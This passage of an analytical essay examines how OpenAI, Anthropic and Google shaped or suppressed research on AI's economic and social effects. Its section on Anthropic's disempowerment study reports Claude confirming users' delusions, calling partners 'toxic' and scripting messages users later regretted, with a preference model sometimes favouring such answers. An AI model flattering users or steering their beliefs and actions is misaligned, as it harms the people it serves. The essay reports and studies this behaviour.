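The loss of research on gaps in use is the least serious, because surveys can also measure them. OpenAI has published on gender. The study that Cunningham co-wrote sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine, and found that the feminine share rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. That finding was welcome because it showed the gap in overall use closing. The shelved project may have examined a less comfortable question, such as whether women use ChatGPT as much as men at work, but nobody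 outside OpenAI knows.

The environmental case is similar. Altman wrote in a June 2025 essay that an average ChatGPT request used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and a tiny fraction of a teaspoon of water. He gave no method and the company released no supporting research with the figure, so nobody could check whether it included long requests, image generation or training. A proper study might have confirmed the number.

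Saunders argues that the missing environmental study matters for current legislation. Five states, including California and Ohio, have passed bills on how to share the costs of data centres, and a rule that starts at 20 megawatts is very different from one that starts at 50. Saunders somewhat overstates what OpenAI could add. The local utility already meters how much power a site draws, and the average energy per request is little help in deciding where to set a threshold. OpenAI's data would be more useful for predicting how quickly total demand will grow.

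Outsiders would lose most in research on career advice and forecasting. An academic can ask ChatGPT a thousand invented questions about whether to study accounting, but can't see whether anxious 19-year-olds get the same answers as confident ones, or what either group does next. Outside forecasters can't test OpenAI's unreleased models.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with what Chatterji has written. According to Tiku, he defended fast publication in July 2026 because the findings then reach decision-makers "while the window for making decisions is still open". That is a good argument for releasing bad news early, but if the rule were in force, his team could publish quickly only when the news was good or a remedy was ready.

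### Suppression or a change of priorities

There is good evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities. Besides Kwon's message, Lehane defended a preference for applied work on the record, and at least one economist left after objecting to limits on publishing. The evidence that OpenAI suppressed finished research is much weaker. No draft has leaked, and none of the anonymous sources has publicly named a blocked paper or described a result that OpenAI hid.

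Lehane was publishing selectively if he stopped a project because of its results, but only choosing topics, as managers everywhere do, if nobody had looked at the data yet. Saunders describes the same five projects as "killed", "sidelined" and "deprioritized". He thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and kept them private, but this is his own inference. He also writes that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the studies would have found, which fits better with projects that never reached a result.

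The list of five may also mislead because of how it was compiled. Research teams often abandon projects, and people who talk to a journalist about a lobbyist's influence will naturally mention the ones that look bad. If OpenAI also dropped a dozen dull or flattering studies in the same period, the five would be weaker evidence of suppression. But a head of lobbying does not normally decide which economic studies continue, and dull studies would give him little reason to get involved. If the sources are right about who made the decisions, it is harder to believe that the five were dropped for routine reasons.

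Political considerations probably affected what OpenAI's economists studied, and OpenAI may have withheld unfavourable results. The effect on the public can be much the same, since the findings are missing in both cases.

### The departures of Hitzig and Mishkin

Two more economic researchers left OpenAI in 2026. Their public statements don't support counting their departures as protests alongside the two that WIRED reported.

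Zoë Hitzig, an economist and another co-author of the ChatGPT study, resigned in February. In a guest essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she left because of advertising, which OpenAI had just begun testing in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would face growing pressure to exploit that information. She did not object to all advertising, and she suggested other ways to pay for free access. On research, she wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She was criticizing the company's priorities and did not accuse it of blocking a paper.

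Tiku's article reports that Mishkin, who left in May, had pushed OpenAI to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT, even though she doubted how much the data can show. The article gives no reason for her departure.

Mishkin's main criticism in the article is nearly the opposite of Cunningham's. She thinks AI companies sometimes focus so much on a future in which every worker is automated that they neglect less dramatic harms, such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring. A company could publish a lot of alarming research and still neglect these harms. Her criticism is also a useful warning to OpenAI's critics, who tend to assume that the missing research is about mass unemployment.

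### The industrial policy paper

OpenAI released a 13-page paper of economic proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026, a date given in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). This was just over three weeks before Sun's essay. The proposals are bolder than one might expect from a company with so much to lose from higher taxes:

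- higher corporate taxes, and a shift in the tax base from payrolls towards capital gains
- a public wealth fund, which AI companies would partly pay for
- a 32-hour working week
- extra support for workers that starts automatically when measures of job displacement pass a set level

None of this commits OpenAI to anything. Saunders notes that the wording is tentative throughout and that a spokesperson declined to name any legislation the company supported.

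The automatic support shows most clearly why the shelved research matters. Congress would have to choose a measure of displacement, decide how to separate AI's effect from an ordinary recession, and set the level at which payments begin. Choosing that level sensibly requires some idea of how many people might lose work and how fast. The wealth fund and the tax changes raise the same problem, because a government that moves away from taxing wages needs to estimate how much wages will shrink as a share of the economy. Long-run forecasting, one of the subjects Lehane reportedly killed or sidelined, is meant to supply such estimates.

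The other four subjects matter less here. A study of rural users might help a government decide where to offer support, but it isn't needed to design a wealth fund, and the environmental work has little to do with these proposals. Saunders attributes both the paper and the dropping of the studies to the same global affairs operation, and thinks both keep the debate on terms OpenAI prefers. He may be right, though he acknowledges that the two may not have been coordinated.

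The paper also provides a way to test the reported rule, because OpenAI has had published solutions to job displacement since April. If the company held back findings only until it had solutions, it should now be free to release what it knows about displacement, including forecasts. Continuing to hold them back would mean that the lack of a solution was not the real reason.

### Staff pressure on the company

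OpenAI's employees also influence its leaders. During 2026, they pushed the leaders on politics and had more success than the economists appear to have had with publishing.

Much of the argument was about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry, and has campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised the group $50 million and had given $25 million. This was their own money, and OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* casts doubt on OpenAI's claim, because one of the group's operatives had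 described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

Employees confronted Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May, one of them told Transformer. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, based on internal Slack messages, that on 1 June Kwon gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's political activity. OpenAI published the post the same day, distancing itself from the group.

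Some employees then gave their own money to the other side. By mid-July, seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). This was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given, so it mattered mainly as a public sign of disagreement.

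At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction". The change may be less firm than the headlines suggested. In October the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 ran an article, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, about a $25 million gift from the couple to the same group. The article may refer to the original donation, but if the gift was new, the employees won much less than they seemed to.

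OpenAI's positions on legislation changed as well. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the company had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly the technology was advancing.

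Both explanations are probably partly true. The timing supports the employees' account of the donation, since they had complained about the group for months and Brockman announced his decision to them. Their influence on the bills is harder to separate from other causes. Curi's sources also pointed to safety incidents, a growing political backlash, and executives' belief that some regulation was coming and that it was better to shape it. The employees have an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting its positions as a response to evidence.

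On 1 October, the day after news of Brockman's decision broke, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended the firings as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Companies can have good reasons to punish leaks, but much of what the public knows about the economic research dispute, including Kwon's message, came from people who shared internal information, and staff who fear for their jobs will share less.

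The employees who changed OpenAI's politics also had bargaining power that its economists mostly lack. Curi attributes this power to scarcity, since few people can build the best models and rivals have offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI would find it hard to do without them, but it carried on after losing Cunningham, Hitzig and Mishkin within nine months. The staff's campaign was about donations and safety laws, and none of the five shelved projects is known to have restarted because of it. Economists may gain some leverage now that Google and Anthropic are hiring prominent ones, though a researcher who moves to a rival usually has to leave the data behind.

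## The Anthropic Institute

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, had a new employer by March. Anthropic hired her for the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank that opened on 11 March, as Ekpotu (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The institute combines three research teams that Anthropic already had:

- the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of what they can do
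- Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI and how it affects them
- Economic Research, which studies jobs and the wider economy and produces the Anthropic Economic Index

The institute started with about 30 people. According to Field's article *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs the institute as head of public benefit, expected that number to double every year. The launch came days after Anthropic sued the US government for labelling it a supply-chain risk, and in a year when the company reportedly planned to go public. Clark told Field that he had been thinking about such a role since November and that the lawsuit had not directly changed the research plans.

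### How separate it is from the lobbyists

Clark had been Anthropic's head of public policy for more than five years. Sarah Heck, who previously worked at the payments company Stripe and at the White House National Security Council, took over the policy team when he moved. The team had tripled during 2025 and was about to open an office in Washington.

Anthropic's launch announcement divides work between the institute and the Public Policy team. The policy team covers subjects on which the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls, model transparency and energy prices, while the institute studies open questions, such as how AI will affect jobs. Anthropic describes the policy team's work as informing and shaping AI governance, which in practice includes lobbying.

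This is better than the arrangement WIRED reported at OpenAI, where the chief economist answered to the head of lobbying. An Anthropic economist whose draft is awkward for the company doesn't formally need Heck's approval. But the separation is more recent and less complete than the announcement suggests. Clark moved directly from policy to the Institute, and he told Field that he had spent much of the previous year on policy matters such as SB 53, a California law on AI transparency.

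Some of the institute's work also directly supports the company's political positions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on the institute's pages, gives Anthropic's internal figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Outsiders have wanted such figures for years. The post links them to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the pace of frontier development. The figures may be accurate, but the choice of topic fits his campaign.

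Anthropic has since announced its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. If the institute ever reports to him, Anthropic will have the same arrangement that critics object to at OpenAI, where Chris Lehane runs global affairs.

### What protects the researchers

Neither the launch announcement nor the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May gives the institute's staff a right to publish. Clark didn't mention one either when Field asked what would happen if the research made the company look bad. The public position is roughly this:

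| Possible protection | What Anthropic has said at the launch or in the agenda |
|---|---|
| Right to publish | A general promise to publish findings, with no rule on who approves a paper or how a researcher could appeal |
| Budget | No figure and no guaranteed minimum |
| Computing power | No reserved share; the company allocates it week by week |
| Reporting line | Clark leads the institute; nothing on who may overrule him |
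| Outside board | None |

When Field asked about embarrassing results, Clark said that Anthropic's founders have similar values on disclosure. He added that the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets it pursue goals other than profit, and that he and Amodei had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency. He may well be right about all this, but a junior economist can't appeal to a conversation between two founders, and either of them could change his mind or leave.

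The institute's closest equivalent to an outside board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic working for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic drew up the institute's agenda with the trust and expects the institute's work to inform the trust. This usefully gives the researchers an audience besides the sales staff, but the agenda does not give the trust any say over whether the institute publishes a particular paper.

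Anthropic has made a firmer promise to outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) limited the company's review of the work to user privacy, information that would help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The meaning of "confidential information" and "accuracy" could be disputed, but a written limit is much better than none, and Anthropic could offer its own employees similar terms.

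Field asked Clark whether long-term research was safe while the dispute with the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's revenue. Clark said he had "no concerns". "People tend to buy trust," he said, and the company had always seen its safety work as "not a cost center but a profit center". Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a new charitable fund in October, similarly says that the company keeps its safety research in-house because that work has for-profit value as well as a public benefit.

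Clark's answer is probably sincere, and it is more reassuring than a promise to keep paying for research out of goodwill, because a profitable activity tends to survive budget cuts. But the argument only covers research that makes customers trust Anthropic more, and it would also justify dropping a study that would drive customers away.

### Two findings that don't flatter Claude

Anthropic has published research that a company worried only about sales would have kept to itself. Two studies stand out.

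*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Claude sometimes leaves people worse at running their own lives. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and two at outside institutions. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions go against their values. A chat transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the study mostly measures whether a conversation had the potential to lead to disempowerment.

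The researchers took about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, covering one week in December 2025. After filtering out purely technical chats, they had another Claude model rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" and checked its ratings against human ones. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

- distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirms a delusion: about 1 in 1,300 conversations
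- distorted value judgments, for example when Claude declares a partner "toxic": about 1 in 2,100
- distorted actions, for example when Claude scripts a message that the user sends word for word: about 1 in 6,000

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. The problem was worst in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and almost absent in software development.

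The study's evidence that users regret decisions they made with Claude comes from about 50 instances in which people had apparently sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These instances show that such regret happens, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. Anthropic did not measure how many users regret such decisions, though news of the study can give that impression.

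Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgments or scripts, but not when they had acted on false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training a model to please people may therefore make this problem worse, and fixing it could make the product less popular.

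The other study, by Shen and Tamkin, is an experiment on 52 software developers. They randomly assigned some of the developers to use AI while learning something new, then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper on how people acquire skills, summarises the results. The AI users scored 17 percent lower and had not finished the task significantly faster. The lowest scores came from those who had handed the work over to the AI.

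The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but the sample was small. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. The participants were also still learning, and an expert working on familiar code might save time and lose nothing. Still, evidence that such a product may not save trainees time and may teach them less does not help Anthropic sell Claude to software developers.

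### How Anthropic summarised the bad news

A company may soften a candid paper by its in-house researchers when presenting it to the public. This happened to a small degree with the disempowerment study. Sharma and colleagues report that the problem appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, which coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They stress that this doesn't show the models caused the increase, since the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

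Anthropic's public summary reports the increase and lists several possible explanations, but leaves out the two model releases, the detail that pointed most directly to particular Anthropic products. It also places some of the responsibility on users, describing the pattern as people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude obliges. That fairly describes many of the conversations, and the summary openly reports most of the unpleasant results, including the thumbs-up finding.

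### Sacks's charge and the replies

The best-known attack on Anthropic's motives came five months before the institute. In October 2025, Clark wrote in an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

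Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he made several points in reply:

- Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its differences in a factual way.
- It backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and it would have preferred a single federal standard.
- Simple rules with size thresholds would protect start-ups.
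- AI products should carry the equivalent of a label, as food and medicine do, and openness now could help avoid the sort of reactive regulation that befell nuclear power.

A week later, Amodei published a longer statement about what he called inaccurate claims, and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance on using AI for purposes such as medical breakthroughs. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, also defended the company as one of "the good guys". Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic and Sacks is a venture capitalist, so neither was neutral.

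Clark's argument about SB 53 is stronger than Sacks's. Rules that exempt small companies put most of their cost on Anthropic and its direct competitors, so they would be a poor way to crush start-ups. Anthropic does have a subtler advantage, because complying with a transparency law costs less for a company that already publishes a lot. Export controls fit Sacks's theory better. Amodei wants stricter limits on sending advanced chips to China, citing national security, but such limits would also hold back some of Anthropic's strongest rivals.

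Sacks was also attacking an essay and a legislative strategy, and he did not identify an error in any of Anthropic's research. His charge matters for the institute because he identified a motive, Anthropic's desire for stricter rules. The company has donated to Public First Action, which campaigns on AI policy. It described the gift as one way to get people to pay more attention to the policy debate, and alarming research can also draw that attention.

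### What unfavourable findings can prove

When a company releases bad news about itself, this is evidence that its researchers are independent only if the release hurts the company. People often treat such news as proof of independence because they think a controlled research team would never have released it.

Publishing a damaging result is weaker evidence that a research team is independent if the result also helps the company, for example by making it look honest or by strengthening the case for a law it wants. To use invented numbers, suppose an independent team would publish a certain damaging result 90 percent of the time, and a team controlled by management would publish it 20 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of team equally likely should, after seeing the paper, put the chance that the team is independent at about 82 percent. If the result also helped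 the company, so that a controlled team would publish it 70 percent of the time, the reader should put that chance at only about 56 percent.

Nobody knows the numbers for Anthropic, but Clark's remark about trust makes the second case more plausible there than at most companies. He has openly said that studying and reporting on safety makes money. A worrying paper also does Anthropic less harm than it would do a competitor, because Anthropic has a reputation as the careful AI company.

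Some alarming findings are more useful to Anthropic than others. A paper showing that Claude can find dangerous security flaws is a warning, but it also advertises Claude's capabilities. The developer experiment has no such benefit, because its results suggest that the product saved little time and taught people less. I would therefore count it as better evidence of candour. The disempowerment study falls in between. It criticises Claude's behaviour and a common training method, but its severe cases are rare and have little to do with the coding work that Anthropic sells to businesses, and Anthropic could present the paper as a sign that it takes safety seriously.

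Results that undercut the company's own warnings would also be informative. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI could disrupt the labour market more than earlier technologies did, and for longer, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience that AI so far seems to complement skilled workers rather than eliminate jobs outright. The two statements are compatible, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei a possible future, but McCrory evidently doesn't feel obliged to sound as worried as his chief executive. A cynic could reply that calm about jobs helps sell Claude to employers. That objection is hard to rule out because almost any finding about AI and work helps Anthropic with some audience.

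### What Anthropic may be leaving out

Anthropic may also be publishing some bad news while holding back worse. The argument for this is based on the company's control over the evidence, not on any named paper that it blocked. Two candid studies don't show how many others stayed unpublished, and Anthropic doesn't publish a list of the projects it started.

Some of the selection is visible in the data the studies used. The disempowerment study covered only consumer conversations, and the 2026 pilot excluded data from Team and Enterprise customers and from those who use Claude through its developer interface. There are good reasons to protect business customers' data, but those customers are the most likely to be using Claude to replace staff, so both studies left out the users whose behaviour matters most for the dispute over jobs. When Anthropic announced the pilot's results, it conceded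 that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' questions rather than those of outside researchers.

The pilot gives one small measure of how much Anthropic cuts when it has promised not to interfere. Its staff removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the categories of conversation they reviewed for each partner, and told the partners why. They mostly shared descriptions of misuse and withheld details of how users got around Claude's safeguards. They also dropped one question from the Oxford study because they suspected its bad wording had produced misleading answers. These cuts are modest and the explanations sensible, but they don't show what happens to internal drafts, which no outside partner is waiting for.

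### McCrory on public costs and profits

McCrory has described a purpose for his team beyond publishing papers. He said at the Harvard forum that he wants to use economics to help Anthropic understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest that "may be implicit in the decisions that we're making" (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026).

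One project studies whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them, which economists call directed technical change. McCrory said he didn't know whether it was possible. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated the event, asked him how he would classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory said it would both help Furman and displace the assistant. His answer shows why steering would be hard, since the same product can help the person who buys it and threaten someone else.

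McCrory deserves credit for publicly acknowledging these trade-offs. But a study of them would be among the most revealing things the institute could produce and among the hardest to release. If his team estimated that a planned feature would add $500 million to revenue and put 20,000 people out of work, the company's leaders would need that estimate, and so would Congress. McCrory said his team's research should "empower society" to make choices that Anthropic shouldn't make alone, which implies publishing it, but he did not commit the company to doing so.

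In its agenda for the institute, Anthropic says it expects the institute to shape company decisions, for example by getting the company to share data "that it otherwise would not", such as the Economic Index. An in-house team can influence the company in ways that outside critics can't, but because it works so closely with the company, some of its best work may end up as confidential advice.

### Grants to outside economists

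Anthropic also pays outside economists. On 27 June 2025, it launched the Economic Futures Program to award research grants, hold policy events and improve data on how people use AI (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic held the events with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics.

Anthropic's first grants offered researchers between $10,000 and $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, for empirical studies they could finish within six months. Anthropic's economists chose the winners and planned 20 to 50 awards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. The grants came to at most about $2.5 million.

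Recipients got advice on analysing the Economic Index, but the offer did not include raw conversations. Anthropic asked recipients to present and share their findings within six months of receiving the money, which favours publication. The programme's page neither mentions nor rules out a right for Anthropic to review drafts, and it names no outside selection panel. An economist hoping for a second grant would know that employees of the company under study judge the applications.

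In June 2026, Anthropic expanded the programme by pledging $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, 80 times the maximum cost of the first round. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the company had found many small grants hard to manage. The fund will mostly pay for projects of $5 million to $30 million, enough for roughly 7 to 40 projects, and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't.

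The fund is for testing remedies such as retraining, wage insurance, guaranteed jobs and long-term basic income. Many of these come from Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, also published in June, so outside researchers will partly be testing the company's proposals. The results won't necessarily favour Anthropic. The agenda invites studies of who would end up paying for taxes on AI companies' profits or on the computing their customers use, and some of those taxes would affect Anthropic. A large randomised trial also generates its own data, so its researchers would depend less on Anthropic's records than researchers using the Economic Index.

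The fund's priorities are mostly about how to respond to disruption, and much less about how much disruption Claude is causing. A university could run a $20 million trial of wage insurance without learning whether Anthropic's customers are laying people off. In the agenda, Anthropic asks grantees to publicly share what they learn at key milestones, but it does not specify who will choose the projects or whether Anthropic can see and comment on results before they appear. Those terms matter more for grants this large than they did for a $50,000 award, because a research centre that has hired 30 people with Anthropic's money will find it hard to fall out with the company.

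## Google and the research it paid for, inside and outside the company

In June 2017, the Open Markets group at New America, a think tank in Washington, praised a European fine on Google, a major donor to New America. Within days, New America's chief executive told the group to leave. Three years later, Google parted with one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, in a dispute over a paper about language models. Google funded both New America and Gebru's work, so comparing the two cases helps show how much it matters whether a critic works at a think tank or inside the company.

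### Open Markets at New America

Google, its parent company's executive chairman Eric Schmidt, and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since it opened in 1999, according to The New York Times' *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (2017). Washingtonian (2018) puts the total at nearly $20 million. The higher figure averages about $1.2 million a year over 18 years, or 3 percent of New America's 2016 revenue. New America could have survived without that money, but it had no endowment, and its internal 2017 budget projected an $11 million fall in net assets. Schmidt had chaired its board until 2016.

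Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, which studied monopolies. In June 2016 the group held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about concentrated corporate power. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why nobody had told Google about the conference. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2017), Lynn replied that the event was public, that its co-sponsor had sought Google employees for a panel, and that his team did not normally warn companies about its work. He had also kept Warren's speech out of New America's annual conference to avoid embarrassing his bosses. Slaughter wrote back that he should "just THINK" about how he was endangering other people's funding.

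In the same email, Slaughter reminded Lynn how hard New America had worked to get him money from 11th Hour, a programme of the Schmidt family's foundation. So Schmidt money seems to have supported Lynn's own work as well as his colleagues'.

A year later, the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets posted a statement of about 150 words praising the fine. The Intercept quotes Lynn advising US regulators to separate ownership of a network from ownership of the products sold on it. New America took the statement off its website and put it back a few hours later. Lynn told The New York Times that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter.

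On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave New America, and gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation. She proposed a "common narrative" in which neither side would disparage the other. Lynn took the story to The New York Times instead. New America fired him on 30 August, the day the article appeared.

### Whether the money was the reason

Lynn said Slaughter had given in to pressure from Google and Schmidt. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) said it was "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied for the group's removal. She said she fired Lynn because he repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google denied any role, and so did Schmidt, according to the political scientist Farrell. Nobody has published a message in which Google asked for Lynn's removal.

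Some evidence supported Slaughter. Open Markets had spent more than ten years at New America, and Google already knew its views. New America had also funded a book by Franklin Foer about the threat from big technology companies. However, Foer told Washingtonian that New America's fundraiser had tried to distance the think tank from the book. New America disputes this. The board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people and reported that most of the employees he spoke to trusted New America's intellectual independence and did not blame funders for Lynn's departure.

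But New America changed its explanation of why the statement had disappeared. Its executive vice president, Tyra Mariani, first said the cause was an internal mistake unrelated to Google. Slaughter then wrote an essay, quoted at length in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, saying she had wanted to check the statement before its release and give the funder a "heads up", so by her own account relations with a donor affected when New America published it.

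Slaughter's complaint about Lynn's behaviour is also hard to separate from the money. She accused him of failing to give notice when his programme's actions affected other programmes, and her 2016 emails show that she was worried about their funding. Google may never have asked for anything, since a chief executive who needs a donor's money and knows the donor is unhappy can work out for herself what would help.

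The economist Brad DeLong, who wrote the Equitable Growth post, also thought it made little sense for Slaughter to send young researchers away with a boss she considered dishonest. If Lynn was dishonest, he argued, New America should have fired him and kept his staff, and if the programme no longer fitted, it should have sent the whole group off with its good wishes. Slaughter answered that firing Lynn alone would have forced his staff and funders to choose between him and New America.

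Lynn's team launched the Open Markets Institute less than three weeks after the firing (Morris, 2017, *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*). The institute had commitments from other funders and did not expect money from Google. Lina Khan, who had worked for Lynn at New America, chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, so the group still had influence after leaving New America.

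New America now publishes how much each donor gives and what the money is for. It decided not to adopt an official policy on whether researchers should warn donors about unwelcome work, the issue Slaughter and Lynn had argued about. Slaughter stayed until June 2026 and is now a senior adviser there, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*.

The less visible effects of Google's donations may have been larger. Google listed 45 nonprofit groups that it funded in 2010 and 170 in 2017. Marc Rotenberg, whose privacy group took no corporate money, told The New York Times that he was finding it harder to recruit partners to criticise Google. Some potential partners may simply have agreed with Google. But groups that avoid criticising a donor don't get into public disputes like Lynn's, so counting those disputes would understate the effect of the donations.

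### Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others on the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their view that a language model strings words together by probability, without understanding what they mean. They warned that ever-larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text that nobody has properly checked, and produce fluent writing that people may trust too readily. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

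In November a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also sent an angry email to an internal group for women at Google, criticising the company's record on diversity. In early December Google cited that email and said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

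Gebru and Google still disagree about how she left. Gebru says that she offered to discuss a leaving date but did not resign, and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that she had resigned. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI*, published later that month, TechRadar wrote of Google "allegedly firing" her.

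Dean's scientific objection was reasonable, because efficiency gains affect how much energy future models will need. But authors can usually fix a gap in a literature review by adding a few paragraphs. Google instead asked these authors to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google held this paper to an unusual standard.

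The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. According to the acknowledgements, seven people had worked on it, and an employer had made some of them remove their names. Mitchell used the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google had fired her in February, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

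### The review of sensitive topics

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a stage to its publication review that year, asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had started in June. Google declined to comment.

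Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of the Reuters report, lists many of the subjects. They include:

- bias in Google's own services
- systems that recommend content, self-driving vehicles, home security and location data
- the oil industry, insurance and telecoms
- China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19

A careless paper on some of these subjects could cause real trouble, and an ordinary company might want a lawyer to read it. Other subjects are closely tied to Google's products. YouTube depends on recommendations, for example, and Google's parent company owns the self-driving car business Waymo. Google said on an internal web page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", but protecting the company's reputation is a poor reason to change a finding.

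Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light:

- **Recommendations.** A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding real challenges. Hasnain, in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, quotes the concerns in a draft, among them disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.
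- **Translation.** The authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to.
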